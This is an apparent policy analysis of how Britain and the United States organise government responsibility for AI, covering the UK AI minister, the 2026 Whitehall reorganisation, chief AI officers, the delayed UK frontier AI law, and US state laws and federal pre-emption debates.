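| Post | Money and purchases | Law | Staff | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI minister | Bids for a budget and sets spending priorities | Can propose bills and regulations | Civil servants in a department | Cannot direct another minister's department |
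| Adviser to the head of government | None | Can suggest changes | Few or none | Depends on the leader's attention |
| Central taskforce | Whatever the leader assigns | Can draft policy | Officials, often borrowed | No legal powers of its own |
| Chief AI officer | Can influence or block an agency's AI purchases | None | Usually a small team | No power over developers, except as a customer |

Suppose AISI warned that a new frontier model could break into the system that pays British pensions. The chief AI officer at the pensions ministry could stop its staff using the model, but that wouldn't stop an attacker from using it. An adviser could tell the Prime Minister about the warning that evening. A minister could start work on a bill, which might become law a year later. Neither AISI nor any of these officials could order the developer to withdraw the model.

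Only the minister would have to explain the outcome to MPs. When the Commons business committee wrote to Britain's AI minister about regulation on 16 September, Narayan (2026) replied within a week, but with little information. He said he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about regulation the week before, and he enclosed an article he had published in The Times. Still, the committee had his answer on the record, whereas an adviser's advice normally stays private.

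### Britain's reorganisation of July 2026

On his first day as Prime Minister, Burnham abolished the science department, DSIT, and divided its work among three others. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, took on AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI. The business department took on science and innovation. The culture department took on online safety and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs government websites.

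He also created an AI Taskforce inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, as its chair. Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. Ollie Ilott runs it as director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

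The government modelled the AI Taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce, which it says showed what a unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can do. The comparison is a bit generous. The Vaccines Taskforce had to secure vaccines, while the AI Taskforce is supposed to transform public services and spread growth across the country, so its success will be harder to judge. The AI Taskforce also answers to more people. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, while the Taskforce itself reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service.

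Narayan's brief is wide. His official profile, *Kanishka Narayan*, lists AI strategy, the Taskforce, AISI and public-sector adoption under the Cabinet Office, along with an AI Economics Institute shared with the Treasury. In the business department he covers AI policy, semiconductors, adoption by companies, and AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages data centres. He no longer covers online safety, which was part of his previous junior post. That should leave him more time for frontier AI, and Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan made UK AI minister* notes that some critics had thought the old remit too wide. But responsibility for a chatbot that harms a child may now be split between two ministers in different departments.

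He controls less than the list suggests. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member, and he works under Jonathan Reynolds in the business department. DSIT had about £14 billion a year, compared with £4 billion at the old business department, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. But the science money went to Reynolds's department, not to an AI budget. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that two departments share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

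The oddest division is in responsibility for the government's own use of AI. Narayan is responsible for getting the public sector to adopt it, but the government's AI incubator, which builds tools for civil servants, is part of GDS and went to the culture department. He therefore has to persuade another minister if he wants the incubator to build something.

### From July to December

The new structure took months to settle. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that ministers admitted on 11 September that parts of DSIT had not yet been reassigned. The Prime Minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, stepped back from full-time work at the end of that month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security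 Institute* (2026). Burnham was still looking for a successor on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says the new adviser would cover AI's effects on jobs as well as frontier models and public services.

Policy moved faster in the autumn. Narayan announced work on near misses and emergency planning in October, and the government tabled its incident-reporting amendment a week later. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

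The committee may matter more than the Taskforce. A Cabinet committee's decisions bind every department, and because the Prime Minister chairs this one, it can quickly settle a dispute between Narayan and the culture secretary. Burnham may have needed the committee partly because he had split the work among three departments.

Supporters of the move can also point to AISI's access to Burnham. Its directors wrote to him on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. But AISI had direct access to Downing Street before it moved, because Leung had been the Prime Minister's adviser and AISI's chief technology officer at the same time.

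### A stronger centre or scattered expertise

Ministers defended the change in the House of Lords, saying that AI now affects every area of policy and should not sit apart from the rest of government. Computer Weekly quotes one of them calling the change "a bold restructuring" that elevates AI. A central office can reach every department, which a science ministry often could not. Dunlop criticises the change in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, but accepts that DSIT struggled at first to exert influence across government.

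Onwurah, the science committee's chair, still thinks abolishing DSIT was a mistake, because it could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, and had just got through the upheaval of being set up. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reports her warning that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention. Peers were blunter, and the title of City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* quotes one of them.

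Estimates of the cost of creating a department vary with what they include. *The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) cites an Institute for Government estimate of about £15 million in direct costs. Dunlop says the total can reach hundreds of millions once it includes new IT, matching civil servants' salaries and lost productivity. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), a consultant who works closely with the government says he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

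GDS is the clearest example of repeated reorganisation. Labour moved it and the AI incubator from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024, then moved both again in 2026. A team that changes department every two years spends a good part of its time adjusting to new budgets and managers.

The critics have a weaker case on frontier safety, because most of the key people stayed. Narayan kept responsibility for AI and gained seniority. Ilott was AISI's founding director, and his previous job already covered AISI, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. AISI moved as a unit. The harm is more likely to be in digital services, where adoption policy and the engineers are now in different departments.

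Ball says that GDS succeeded in its early years because the Cabinet Office, where it then sat, gave it the clout to push reluctant departments, while Dunlop says that it struggled to transform government from there. Both can be right, since GDS's early influence came partly from the Cabinet Office's power to refuse approval for other departments' IT spending. The Taskforce's published remit mentions no such power. If Burnham wants it to change how departments work, he should give it a say over their AI budgets.

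Hillman, in *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, thinks the people in charge matter more than the structure. He would ask whether a minister understands the brief, which Cabinet committees they sit on, and whether they have influence with Downing Street and the Treasury. Narayan does well on most of these criteria, but influence with the Treasury is the difficult one. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* calls his seat at Cabinet "a bit of a sop" that lacks matching resources.

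### AI ministers and advisers elsewhere

France and Canada created senior AI posts before Britain did, as Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* points out. The United Arab Emirates did so years before all three, appointing Omar Al Olama minister of state for AI in October 2017, when he was 27.

Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, took office in May 2025. Like Narayan, he had no department of his own and relied on officials in the industry ministry. The Treasury Board, a separate part of government, sets the rules on how federal departments use automated decisions. Canada had no law on frontier AI when Solomon took office. An earlier bill to regulate AI had died when Parliament closed in January 2025, and he said soon after his appointment that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

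President Trump instead named the venture capitalist David Sacks as his AI and cryptocurrency adviser in December 2024. Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days' work in any year. He did not need Senate confirmation and ran no agency. In December 2025, Trump asked him and the White House science adviser to draft a proposal for a national AI law, which would override state laws if Congress passed it.

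An adviser whom the president trusts can be more powerful than a minister without a budget. But the adviser loses that power when the president stops listening, and Congress has fewer ways to question an adviser than a minister about how they used their power.

### Chief AI officers in the United States, Australia and Britain

In March 2024, under President Biden, a White House budget office memorandum first required federal agencies to name chief AI officers. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the post and gave agencies 60 days to retain or name an officer. The officer promotes AI in the agency, keeps a public list of how the agency uses it and oversees the risks.

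The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them and giving people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report each waiver to the budget office.

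Australia split the work between two roles. Since September 2024, its agencies have had to name "accountable officials", who are responsible for following the government's policy on responsible AI. In November 2025, a plan for the public service added chief AI officers to drive adoption. Where different people hold the two posts, the person who promotes a new tool does not also check it.

Britain tried a single post for the whole government. In 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) advertised for a Government Chief AI Officer to lead its work on AI across the public sector. The Cabinet Office also sought an AI and Innovation Director to turn AI work across government into one programme, according to an advertisement on the jobs site TechSpark. The two job descriptions overlap. If the chief AI officer's post stayed in GDS, it is now in the culture department, away from the minister responsible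 for AI adoption.

As customers, chief AI officers have some influence over frontier developers. A large agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer supplied full test results, and the developer might agree in order to win the contract. Chief AI officers could get more from developers if they agreed on one list of questions and asked for the same evidence.

### Measuring the results

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in July 2025 that eleven agencies had 1,110 AI uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

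That growth came as agencies were appointing chief AI officers, but also just after ChatGPT had made the technology popular. Every agency had to appoint an officer, so there is no group without one to compare. Some of the increase may also reflect better record-keeping, which would be an achievement for the officers but would not by itself mean that agencies were using more AI. In 2023, the same auditors found that 15 of the 20 agencies reporting AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate lists.

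British experience shows that the number of people using an AI tool is weak evidence of its benefits. The Institute for Government recorded over 1,000 users of Redbox, a tool for summarising policy documents, in two departments. It also reported the government's claim that another tool, Consult, sorted responses to public consultations a thousand times faster than human analysts. Neither figure measures accuracy. In a larger trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The business department evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

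High AI use in the United Arab Emirates does not prove that having an AI minister works. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 59% of the country's working-age people used AI, the highest share in the world, but Singapore, whose minister covers digital policy as a whole, was less than one percentage point behind. Both are rich, well-connected countries whose governments have promoted technology for decades.

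There is good evidence that governments use more AI than they used to, but almost none that any particular government post caused the increase. A government could find out more by introducing chief AI officers in stages. If half its agencies appointed one this year and the other half next year, auditors could compare how many projects in each group reached the public, how many failed a safety check and how long each project took.

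### Promoting AI and overseeing its safety

Narayan is responsible both for attracting AI investment and for AISI, which looks for dangers in the investors' products. If AISI found a serious fault in a model whose developer was about to build a large data centre in Wales, he would have a reason to want it kept quiet. DSIT had the same conflict of interest, since Ilott's old job combined AISI with "AI opportunities". When Leung stepped back, Narayan thanked her for both building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones.

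American chief AI officers face a smaller version of the conflict. The White House described them in 2025 as "change agents and AI advocates", but they can also waive safeguards on high-impact systems. An officer whose success depends on adoption will more easily see a safeguard as an obstacle.

There is a reasonable argument for making one minister responsible for both AI growth and safety. Someone has to weigh the two against each other, and it should be an elected politician who can lose office over the decision. A minister who handled only safety might also have little influence in Cabinet. But this argument supports combining the jobs for the final decision, but not for producing the evidence behind it. In the United States, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and licensed them. Critics stopped trusting its safety judgements, and in 1974 Congress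 gave the licensing to a separate regulator.

AISI does not license anything, so Britain needs a more modest separation. Ministers could keep both briefs if AISI could publish its findings, except details that would help an attacker, without their permission. The directors' letter became public in November because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, and a future prime minister could keep the next one private.

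## What British parties and governments have chosen

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised an office to speed up regulators and a law on frontier AI. It won and set up the office in October. More than two years later there is still no law, and on 6 December 2026 the business secretary argued against passing one.

### What the parties promised in 2024

Britain went into the 2024 general election with no AI-specific law and no AI regulator, as CMS explained in *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024). In its manifesto, *Change* (2024), Labour proposed a Regulatory Innovation Office that would bring together existing government functions and help regulators update their rules and approve products faster. Labour also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating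 sexually explicit deepfakes. The manifesto did not specify what the developers would have to do or who would check that they did it, and it did not promise an AI minister or chief AI officers.

The two pledges were easy to confuse. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted in its election guide, *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, that it was unclear whether the new office would also oversee the patchwork of AI regulation.

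Labour had been more specific in February 2024. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreements with a statutory code. Developers would have to hand over their test data and explain what they were testing for. They would also have to tell the government when they planned to build a model above a certain level of capability, and to test it for safety under independent oversight. According to Osborne Clarke, Labour meant to make sure that companies kept to the existing voluntary codes, not to disrupt them.

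Kyle's plan was stronger than California's SB 53 in one way, because officials would have known about a model before training began and could have asked what the company meant to do with it. The manifesto included none of this detail.

The Conservatives proposed no new duties for developers. In *Clear Plan. Bold Action. Secure Future*, the party described Britain as "already leading global work on AI safety" and promised to continue investing over £1.5 billion in computing clusters, partly for research into safe use. This continued their policy in government, which the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) summarised as existing regulators applying common principles, plus voluntary testing of frontier models by the AI Safety Institute. Ministers expected to need some mandatory measures eventually, but warned that rules made too soon could "quickly become out of date", in a passage quoted by TIME.

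The Conservatives promised to double digital and AI expertise in the civil service, probably the closest any party came to pledging AI leadership within government. They listed this among ways to cut bureaucracy, alongside a plan to shrink the civil service to its pre-pandemic size. The new experts would have worked on making public services cheaper and better, and few would have read AI developers' safety reports.

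The Liberal Democrats wanted a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework" for AI, as Computing's *Liberal Democrat manifesto* reported. The framework would have made public bodies more open about the AI systems they use. The party also wanted Britain to agree common standards with other countries for testing and auditing AI. It named no new regulator and set no duties specifically for frontier developers.

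The Greens called for a "precautionary regulatory approach", in line with Europe and UNESCO, according to Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024). They did not mention frontier developers either, but their pledge could have gone further than Labour's, because the EU's AI Act was about to become law and a British government that followed Europe closely would have ended up with similar safety duties.

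Reform UK and the SNP do not appear to have proposed any of the three instruments. *Regulation in the UK political parties' election manifestos, 2024* (2024), a partial summary by the Institute of Regulation, lists SNP proposals only on energy and hydrogen.

Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, found AI pledges in nearly all the manifestos, though one didn't mention AI. Most of the pledges had little to do with frontier models. The parties disagreed most clearly about police use of facial recognition. The Conservatives offered officers new powers to use it, while the Liberal Democrats wanted to halt its live use immediately, according to Ropes & Gray's *UK General Election 2024 Party Manifesto Comparison* (2024). Only Labour promised binding rules specifically for frontier developers.

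### How the safety law slipped

The new government weakened its promise within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. None of the roughly 40 bills listed with the speech was about AI.

Kyle, by then technology secretary, said in November that the law would arrive within a year. It would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and the AI Safety Institute (now AISI) independent of ministers. President Trump, who was hostile to foreign rules on American technology companies, returned to office in January 2025, and British ministers delayed the bill until the summer. By June they were planning a wider bill that would also cover developers' use of copyrighted work, and they expected it to take at least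 another year. Copyright had already set musicians, authors and much of the House of Lords against the government, and safety rules for a few companies now had to wait until that much larger dispute was settled.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. That December, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a LabourList article written from inside the party, complained that the government had still not introduced a bill and blamed "competing priorities". By then, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI calling on the government to keep its promise. Work on compulsory pre-release testing lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as Prime Minister, before Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026.

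Burnham's ministers did not rule out a law, but they did not propose one. In September, Narayan told the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan sounded less open to a law at Labour's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

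He reasoned that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a partner at CMS, thought this overstated the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owners rather than a ban on training.

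The argument would not help much even if Narayan were right about the law. Companies train nearly all frontier models abroad, and a British ban on training would not stop those models from reaching British users or attacking British systems. For example, when the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

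By 12 October the tone had changed again. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary" but added that no single country could deal with these problems. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a global code on AI.

Narayan began that speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. He used the story to show that institutions matter as much as laws. It also shows the weakness of his own position, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's consent and AISI has no such right.

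### Would a law cost Britain access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's fullest case against legislation on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he told the BBC a law to slow or regulate frontier AI could leave Britain without the most advanced models. He also said that requiring independent testing by law before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

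The loss of access could mean that Britain's hospitals, banks and government departments are unable to buy the best models, or that AISI no longer sees them before release. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator would cost AISI its pre-release access.

Losing the models themselves would be serious. Narayan told Parliament in October that two government pilots had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. If Britain lost the best models while criminals and hostile states kept them, it would be defending government systems with worse tools than its attackers had. This is the strongest form of Reynolds's case, and it gets stronger as models get better at hacking.

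But leaving Britain would be expensive for a developer. Suppose it makes £400 million a year in profit from British customers, and a compulsory test delays its one big release each year by 30 days. Even if it made no profit in Britain during those 30 days, it would lose about £33 million a year, while leaving would cost it the full £400 million. It might still leave, or threaten to, in order to discourage bigger markets from copying the rule. A small developer with few British customers would have less reason to stay.

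AISI's early access is easier to withdraw. Because it is voluntary, a developer can end it and carry on selling in Britain. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, answers Reynolds by saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. If those terms included a test before release, a developer that shut out AISI would lose its British customers. Testers would get the model, though a company with no choice might give them less candid help.

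Recent events also count against the idea that Britain keeps its access by not legislating. The US export order in June cut British users off from Anthropic's best models, although Britain had no frontier AI law. In September, Radio Royal's *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. At about the same time, the White House was asking to review American models before AISI could. Narayan said in October that ministers had spent several weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep AISI's early access, including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland.

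The talks had some success. AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October, and it has since found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. Reynolds could fairly say that diplomacy worked and that a law might have hindered it. A law would also be useless against an order from Washington, since an American company will obey its own government first. It would help only where a developer is free to share a model and prefers not to. Nobody outside Anthropic and the two governments knows whether a government order or the company's own preference explains what happened with its model.

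Other countries' experience gives Reynolds limited support. The main American companies still sell in the EU, despite its safety duties and fines. In the GovAI figures that critics of the British cyber bill cite, only four more releases in every hundred are delayed or withheld in the EU than in Britain, and EU law probably does not explain the whole difference. The EU is a much bigger market, so Britain might do worse. But South Korea, whose economy is about half the size of Britain's, also has a law on frontier models, so it is hard to argue that no country could pass one alone. The South Korean law has tiny penalties and does not require a government test before release. This suggests that a country of Britain's size can ask for safety reports without losing the models, but it is unclear whether it could insist on testing them first.

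The government has also undercut Reynolds's argument with its own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith applies the same argument to the bill, opposing its inspection powers partly because she thinks they could lose Britain early access to models. If ministers think that risk is worth taking to protect power stations and hospitals from cyberattack, they need to explain why it is too great to take to protect people from biological weapons.

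Reynolds makes a stronger argument about the limits of a British law. It could not stop a company in California from training a dangerous model or using it in-house, and a British ban on superintelligence would mostly apply to people who were not building it. He compared making rules with no one to regulate to having all the players and no rules. These limits are a good reason to be modest about a domestic law and to keep working on an international one, but they don't justify going without safety reports that developers already write for California and Brussels and could send to London with almost no extra effort.

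MPs could easily test the access argument. Byrne's committee could ask each developer it has already questioned to state in writing whether it would withhold models from Britain over a duty to report incidents, a duty to share test results, or a compulsory test. The companies would have a reason to exaggerate, but those that have asked for regulation elsewhere would be embarrassed to threaten publicly to leave over a reporting duty.

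### Party positions in late 2026

Opposition parties have become more interested in frontier AI since the election. The Greens put forward a new policy in September, which Radio Royal described as a crackdown. At Prime Minister's Questions, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the threat from AI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" and suggested he was open to cross-party talks. The Liberal Democrats' *Policy Paper 158* proposes a national AI strategy covering regulation, skills and computing power.

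The table gives the date of each position. The entries for the Conservatives, Reform UK and the SNP come from 2024, and those parties may have changed their policies since.

| Party | Safety reporting and testing | Regulator or innovation office | AI leadership in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ministers (December 2026) | Incident reporting through the cyber bill, voluntary testing | Innovation office, no frontier regulator | AI minister, AI Taskforce and Cabinet committee |
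| Liberal Democrats (2024) | Shared international standards for testing and audit | Framework for all sectors, no named regulator | More openness about public-sector AI, no named post |
| Greens (2024, with a tougher policy in September 2026) | Precautionary rules in line with Europe | No named body | No named post |
| Conservatives (2024) | Voluntary testing | Existing regulators | Double the digital and AI expertise in the civil service |
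| Reform UK (2024) | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |
| SNP (2024) | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |

The table does not show how much the parties disagree internally. Labour is the most divided. Byrne and many backbenchers want the law the manifesto promised, and the business committee argued in its November report for a legal right of access to models. The LabourList article went further, proposing a ban on superintelligence with AISI as the regulator, whereas the committee wants AISI to stay out of enforcement. Among Conservatives, Lord Holmes wants an AI Authority, but the bill to create it is his own and does not commit his party.

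Outside the parties, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, also called for testing before release to become the norm, shortly before Reynolds spoke. A minister could agree with her and still oppose a law requiring tests, since companies can follow a norm voluntarily. But several companies did not keep the Seoul commitments, which were also meant to establish norms.

### Why the office came first

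Labour set up the Regulatory Innovation Office about three months after entering government. By December 2026, Labour had been in power for 29 months and had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

Much of the difference is procedural. The office needed no act of Parliament, because it gathered existing functions into one team without changing any regulator's powers. A minister could announce it, give it a few million pounds and appoint its chair later. A frontier law has to define which models it covers, what their developers must report, who reads the reports and what happens to a company that refuses. The manifesto had settled none of these questions, and any of them can delay a bill.

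The office was also politically easier than the frontier law. Companies waiting for product approvals wanted it, and hardly anyone stood to lose from it. If it failed, a few drones would be approved no faster than before. The frontier law would put duties on companies whose data centres and investment the government was trying to attract, and would annoy an American president who had threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. It would protect the whole population, but most people would never know whether a particular safety test had prevented anything.

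Procedure and politics do not excuse all of Britain's delay. California's legislature passed SB 53 in about nine months in 2025, even though most of the companies it covers are based in the state and lobbied over the details. The legislature had already debated a stricter bill the year before, which helped, but Britain could have drawn on the outcome of that debate.

Labour has also shown that it can pass AI laws when it wants to. The other half of its manifesto sentence, the ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, is now law. Narayan boasted in October of banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and of standing up to "the richest man in the world". Elon Musk's companies did not leave Britain as a result. The deepfake ban was easier to write because it covers one act that almost everybody finds repellent, and victims could tell MPs what had happened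 to them. A frontier AI law is meant to work before there are victims, so ministers who wait for the same kind of pressure will probably get it only after a disaster.

The government chose to combine safety with copyright, which lengthened the delay. A short bill requiring frontier developers to give British officials their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports could have gone ahead without settling what developers owe copyright holders. Ministers could still introduce one, and leave compulsory testing and the power to block a release for a later bill.

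## What American parties, states and administrations have chosen

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not passed one. Legislators in all three states gave up part of what they first wanted. The main argument in Washington is now about how much of those state laws a federal law should override.

### The Biden order and SB 1047

President Biden created the first American reporting duty for frontier developers by executive order in October 2023. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the weights and what its safety tests had found. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Officials would have learned of a model before training started, which SB 53 does not require.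 But a president could end the duty alone, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote a much tougher bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, to hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were. The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1.

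OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed Scott Wiener's SB 1047, while Anthropic decided after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Wiener's fellow Democrats were split too. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two senior members of Congress from California, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a compute threshold, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also has one.

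### What the states gave up

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the expert study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener modeled SB 53 on its emphasis on transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, found that none of the newer bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. SB 53 also left out the earlier bill's duties on computing providers. Legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text.

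SB 53 also carries smaller fines than SB 1047 proposed. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a developer 10% of its spending on computing power to train the model. If that spending was $500 million, the fine could have reached $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove its release ban, annual audit and employee protections.

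Illinois's law, SB 315, requires the annual audit that California and New York had dropped. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but CSIS notes that it is not close to passing. A Massachusetts bill would leave audits optional.

CSIS sees an emerging consensus, since the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that matched industry practice became law. There is a real consensus on publishing frameworks, but many companies already did so and had little reason to fight the requirement. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the frameworks are enough. Illinois's audit requirement suggests that legislators can now pass more than they could in 2025.

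### Pre-emption as the price of a federal law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can write a law as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Center for American Progress (2025) gives the Clean Air Act as an example of a floor. It also distinguishes pre-emption from a moratorium, which pauses the states' authority without setting a federal standard.

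Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so neither party can usually pass an AI law alone. Many Republicans and most large developers want a single set of national rules. Supporters of safety duties want the federal government to impose some, and the main thing they can offer in return is an end to stricter state laws.

The three states copied each other's frontier laws so closely that a developer can write one framework for all of them. The companies' argument that they cannot sensibly train one model to fifty sets of rules is therefore a weak objection to these laws for now. It will become stronger if states start to require different tests or set their own limits on training.

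In 2025, Republican leaders twice tried to pre-empt state AI laws without giving much in return. The House put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into that summer's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports.

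State politicians of both parties had warned against the second attempt at pre-emption. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called pre-emption with no federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called pre-emption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states were writing their own rules and their members of Congress did not want to override them.

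Trump then tried to pre-empt state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

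In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short list of recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws the administration considered cumbersome. In June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first detailed proposal to offer something in exchange for overriding state laws. Their draft Great American AI Act combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on developing models. It ran to 269 pages, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

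Seven weeks later the same pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which took the frontier rules from the draft and narrowed the override. It would displace state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

### One Illinois developer under four proposals

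In 2028, when the state's main duties are in force, a large developer covered by the Illinois law must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report critical safety incidents. It must not punish employees who report dangers. The same developer might also run a chatbot that has to follow a state law protecting children.

| State duty | December 2025 order | March 2026 recommendations, if enacted | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
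|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Stays unless a court strikes it down | Overridden | Overridden for three years | Overridden, with a federal duty instead |
| Annual audit | Stays unless a court strikes it down | Overridden | Overridden for three years | Overridden, with a federal duty instead |
| Report incidents to the state | Stays unless a court strikes it down | Overridden | Overridden for three years | Overridden, with a federal duty instead |
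| Protect employees who report dangers | Stays unless a court strikes it down | Probably overridden | Unclear, but the draft has its own protections | Probably stays |
| Protect children who use the chatbot | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The entries for children's safety in the March column rest on the December order, which told the drafters to leave such laws alone.

The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date. If Congress had passed the draft in March 2027, Illinois could enforce its audit requirement again from March 2030. Under the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could not enforce it again unless Congress changed the law.

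The developer in the example would still have a framework, an audit and a duty to report, because the federal versions would apply to it. But Illinois would lose the ability to improve on those requirements. A state that wanted developers to mark every change to a framework, or to publish their test scores, would have to ask Congress.

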